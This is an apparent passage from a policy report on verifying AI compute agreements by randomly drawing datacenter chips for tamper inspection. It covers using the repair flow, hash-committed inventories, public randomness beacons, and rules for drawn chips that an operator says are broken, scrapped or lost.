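If the invented operator replaces 5,000 chips a year, 299 fleet-wide draws would add about one removal for every 17 repairs. The same technicians could do the work, using the same spare parts and shipping company. To catch tampering with 0.1% of chips, the verifier would need one draw for every 1.7 repairs, which would be a noticeable burden. If the operator replaces only 450 chips a year, even 299 draws would add about two removals for every three repairs.

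Supporting random inspections seems to be the best use of the repair flow. The flow provides people, parts and transport that a random inspection scheme would otherwise have to pay for, but it does not provide a sample that the verifier can trust.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) was an early proposal for random chip inspections that used maintenance in this way. Every two weeks, the US Bureau of Industry and Security would draw a new random sample of chips and call them in, much as in Avellar and Grunewald's return requests. The plan was meant to find smuggled chips, but staff would also look for visible tampering.

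CNAS estimated that data centers already make 10 to 100 times as many swaps as its scheme would require. To catch the smuggling of 10,000 chips out of a million within six months, the bureau would need to inspect about one chip in 2,000 each year. Out of every 2,000 chips, CNAS expected about 100 to fail each year. It had no failure data for export-controlled chips in busy data centers, so it multiplied NVIDIA's rated failure rate for the A100, about 0.9% a year, by five. It chose five because an older GPU had failed about five times as often as specified.

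Delta's actual replacement rate is only nine per 2,000 chips, which is still many more swaps than the one inspection. But a verifier checking a single operator with 100,000 chips needs to examine a much larger share, about six in every 2,000. At Delta's rate, those inspections would increase the number of swaps by about two thirds.

The scheme also needs replacement chips. CNAS proposed a reserve of 100, which it expected to cost $4 million, or $800,000 a year over five years. Some operators already have spares nearby. Lenovo Press lists on-site spare nodes as part of the standard warranty for a 72-GPU rack. But the supplier may have to approve any new arrangement, since NVIDIA tells customers to repair its DGX GB200 systems only with parts it supplies.

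If the operator permanently exchanges each drawn chip for a new one, the supplier could reduce the cost by testing the inspected chip and adding it to its stock of replacements for other customers. With 5,000 repairs a year, the supplier could probably easily use 299 healthy chips, provided its customers accept refurbished parts.

### A workable protocol

A fleet-wide draw is only as good as the procedure around it. If the operator can change its inventory list after learning which chips were drawn, or say that a drawn chip broke yesterday, it can still choose what inspectors see. For the invented operator, the following steps could take place every two weeks:

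1. The operator gives the verifier a list of every chip it owns, with its serial number and location. The list includes spares, broken chips and chips in transit.
2. At the same time, it reports every chip that has failed.
3. Both sides record a hash of these two lists with independent parties, so that nobody can change the lists later.
4. A few minutes later, at a time fixed in advance, a public source produces a random value, which determines the 12 chips to inspect.
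5. Inspectors or outside technicians photograph and seal the drawn chips as soon as they can reach them, and remove them within 48 hours. The operator gets replacements from an agreed stock.
6. Inspectors confirm that they have the right chips and examine them. Both sides then update the inventory.

Twelve draws every two weeks make 312 a year, which gives a yearly detection chance of just under 96%. If the tampering continues, the verifier would need an average of about 100 draws, or about four months, to pick its first tampered chip.

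The operator could leave tampered chips off the list used for random selection, so the verifier needs its own records of how many chips the operator has. These could come from the manufacturer and be updated after each sale or repair. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors can also count the chips and check their identifiers on site. An operator can use outside record-keepers and still keep its chips' locations secret. In the system that Karamuk and colleagues describe, outside servers receive only hashes of the items, each mixed with a secret random value so that nobody can guess the item from its hash.

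The operator must also be unable to register several lists in secret and show the verifier only the one with the draw that suits it best. If it could choose among five lists, each leading to a different draw with a 95% chance of detection, it would escape 23% of the time instead of 5%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the two sides agree on a name for each audit in advance. Each server accepts only one list under that name. The verifier requires a receipt from every server and afterwards checks which list each one holds, so the operator can't abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault. This works as long as at least one server is honest, so if each government ran a server, each could rely on its own.

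**Reporting faults before the draw.** An operator whose tampered chip is drawn could claim that it has just failed and been scrapped. If the operator has to report all failures before the draw, that claim is very unlikely to be true, because the chip would have to have failed since the draw. At a 5% annual failure rate and with a 48-hour deadline, the chance of this for a particular chip is about one in 3,650. Among 312 drawn chips a year, it would happen about once every 12 years. With a 30-day deadline, it would happen more than once a year, and the verifier would find it much harder to tell an honest failure from an excuse.

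### Randomness that neither side controls

Neither the operator nor the verifier should pick the chips. If the verifier did, the operator could accuse it of choosing the most sensitive servers.

A low-tech solution is to roll dice in public. Colorado chooses the ballots for its election audits with 20 rolls of a ten-sided die, according to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018). A computer program turns the resulting 20-digit number, called a seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. For chips, the program could hash the seed with each serial number and select the 12 chips with the lowest hashes. Anyone with the seed and the inventory can check the selection by repeating the calculation.

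The chips' identifiers and their order in the list need to be fixed before anyone knows the seed. In an election audit, someone who knows the seed before the ballots are in a fixed order can arrange them so that the audit picks only harmless ones. An operator that knew the seed early could likewise give its tampered chips identifiers or list positions that the program wouldn't select.

Dice require both sides to send someone to each draw, so a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values on a fixed schedule, may be more practical for a draw every two weeks. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a beacon run by the US standards agency that publishes a 512-bit value about once a minute. Each value is time-stamped, digitally signed, and linked to the earlier ones so that nobody can quietly replace an old value. NIST lists selecting officials for financial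 audits as a possible use.

A Chinese operator would have good reason to distrust a beacon run by a US agency. NIST's design lets users combine values from several beacons, so each country could contribute one. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, a beacon run jointly by a group of independent organizations. It produces a value every three seconds, and nobody can predict or change that value unless enough of the organizations collude.

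The two sides could also generate the randomness themselves. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) describes a scheme for assigning legal cases in which each participant chooses a secret number and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers, and a calculation combines them into the result. Nobody can change their number after seeing the others, because it would no longer match the hash they published.

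However, the last person to reveal a number can work out the result first and then refuse to reveal their number. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes two remedies that developers have used: a calculation too slow for anyone to learn the result before they must reveal their number, and a deposit that participants lose if they refuse. For chip inspections, the agreement could treat an operator's refusal as a failed inspection. There should be no second draw, which would give the operator another chance at a better result.

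The verifier can keep the selection secret until inspectors arrive by combining a secret number with a beacon. It chooses the number and gives the operator a hash of it. The beacon then publishes its next value, and the two numbers together determine which chips are selected. Only the verifier knows the selection, but it couldn't have influenced the result because it chose its number before the beacon value existed. After the inspection, the verifier reveals its number so that the operator can check the selection.

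None of this proves that inspectors examined the chips the draw selected. Only people who were there can confirm that, as *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* says of election audits. Someone both sides trust has to watch the technician remove the chip, or at least check its identity before it leaves the building.

### When a drawn chip is unavailable

Some randomly selected chips really will be broken, away for repair or missing. The two sides should agree in advance on what happens in each case, because an operator whose tampered chip is selected will look for the most lenient rule.

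| What the operator says about the chip | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| It had already failed | The chip must be on the fault list, and the operator must hand it over anyway |
| It failed after the draw | The operator hands it over with its logs, and inspectors check whether the damage matches the reported fault |
| The supplier has it | The supplier confirms this and holds the chip for inspection |
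| It has been scrapped | The operator shows a destruction certificate issued before the draw, and the chip should already be off the inventory |
| It has moved to another site | The other site must produce it by the same deadline |
| It is needed for an important job | Inspectors seal the server immediately, and the operator gets a short, fixed extension |
| It is lost | The verifier treats it as a tampered chip until the operator produces it |

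A chip's failure therefore never justifies withholding it from inspection. Inspectors may not be able to completely rule out tampering with a dead chip, but they can still examine its board and packaging. If the chip is too damaged even for that, the verifier should treat it as lost unless the operator can show what happened.

The operator might also claim it has just shipped the chip elsewhere. Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, like the holding times at nuclear fuel plants. A supplier that wants a failed chip back quickly would need an exception, but the supplier could hold the chip at its depot for inspectors.

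Treating every lost chip as a tampered one has a precedent in election audits. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) considers what auditors should do when the list of ballots is wrong and they can't find a ballot they selected. It proves that they only have to assume the worst about the ballots they draw and can't find, not about every missing ballot, as long as they know the maximum number of ballots that could exist.

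For chips, the manufacturer's records could supply that maximum. Suppose the records show that the operator has 100,000 chips, but the operator lists only 99,000. The verifier would add 1,000 blank entries to the list and draw from all 100,000. If it draws a blank, the operator has to explain where a chip has gone. With 299 draws, the verifier has a 95% chance of drawing at least one blank. It would have the same chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips if they were listed, so the operator gains nothing by leaving them off.

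When election auditors can't find a ballot, they usually just have to count more ballots, but treating a missing chip as tampered could amount to accusing a government of breaking a treaty. An honest operator with 100,000 chips may occasionally lose one, so the verifier might want to excuse one lost chip a year. However, the operator could then report the first tampered chip drawn as lost, so the verifier would have to draw at least two tampered chips to detect the tampering. With 299 draws, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 80%. Getting back to 95% would take 473 draws, or 628 if the verifier excused two lost chips.

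It may be better to excuse no lost chips but respond to losses in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a procedural violation, which the verifier can establish without proving what the operator was hiding. An agreement could treat a lost chip the same way. CNAS proposes that when an owner fails to send in a chip, the bureau could investigate, visit the site or temporarily block the owner from buying more controlled chips. A verifier could start with a visit and a second, larger random draw, and reserve the harsher measures for an operator that keeps losing the chips it is asked to produce.
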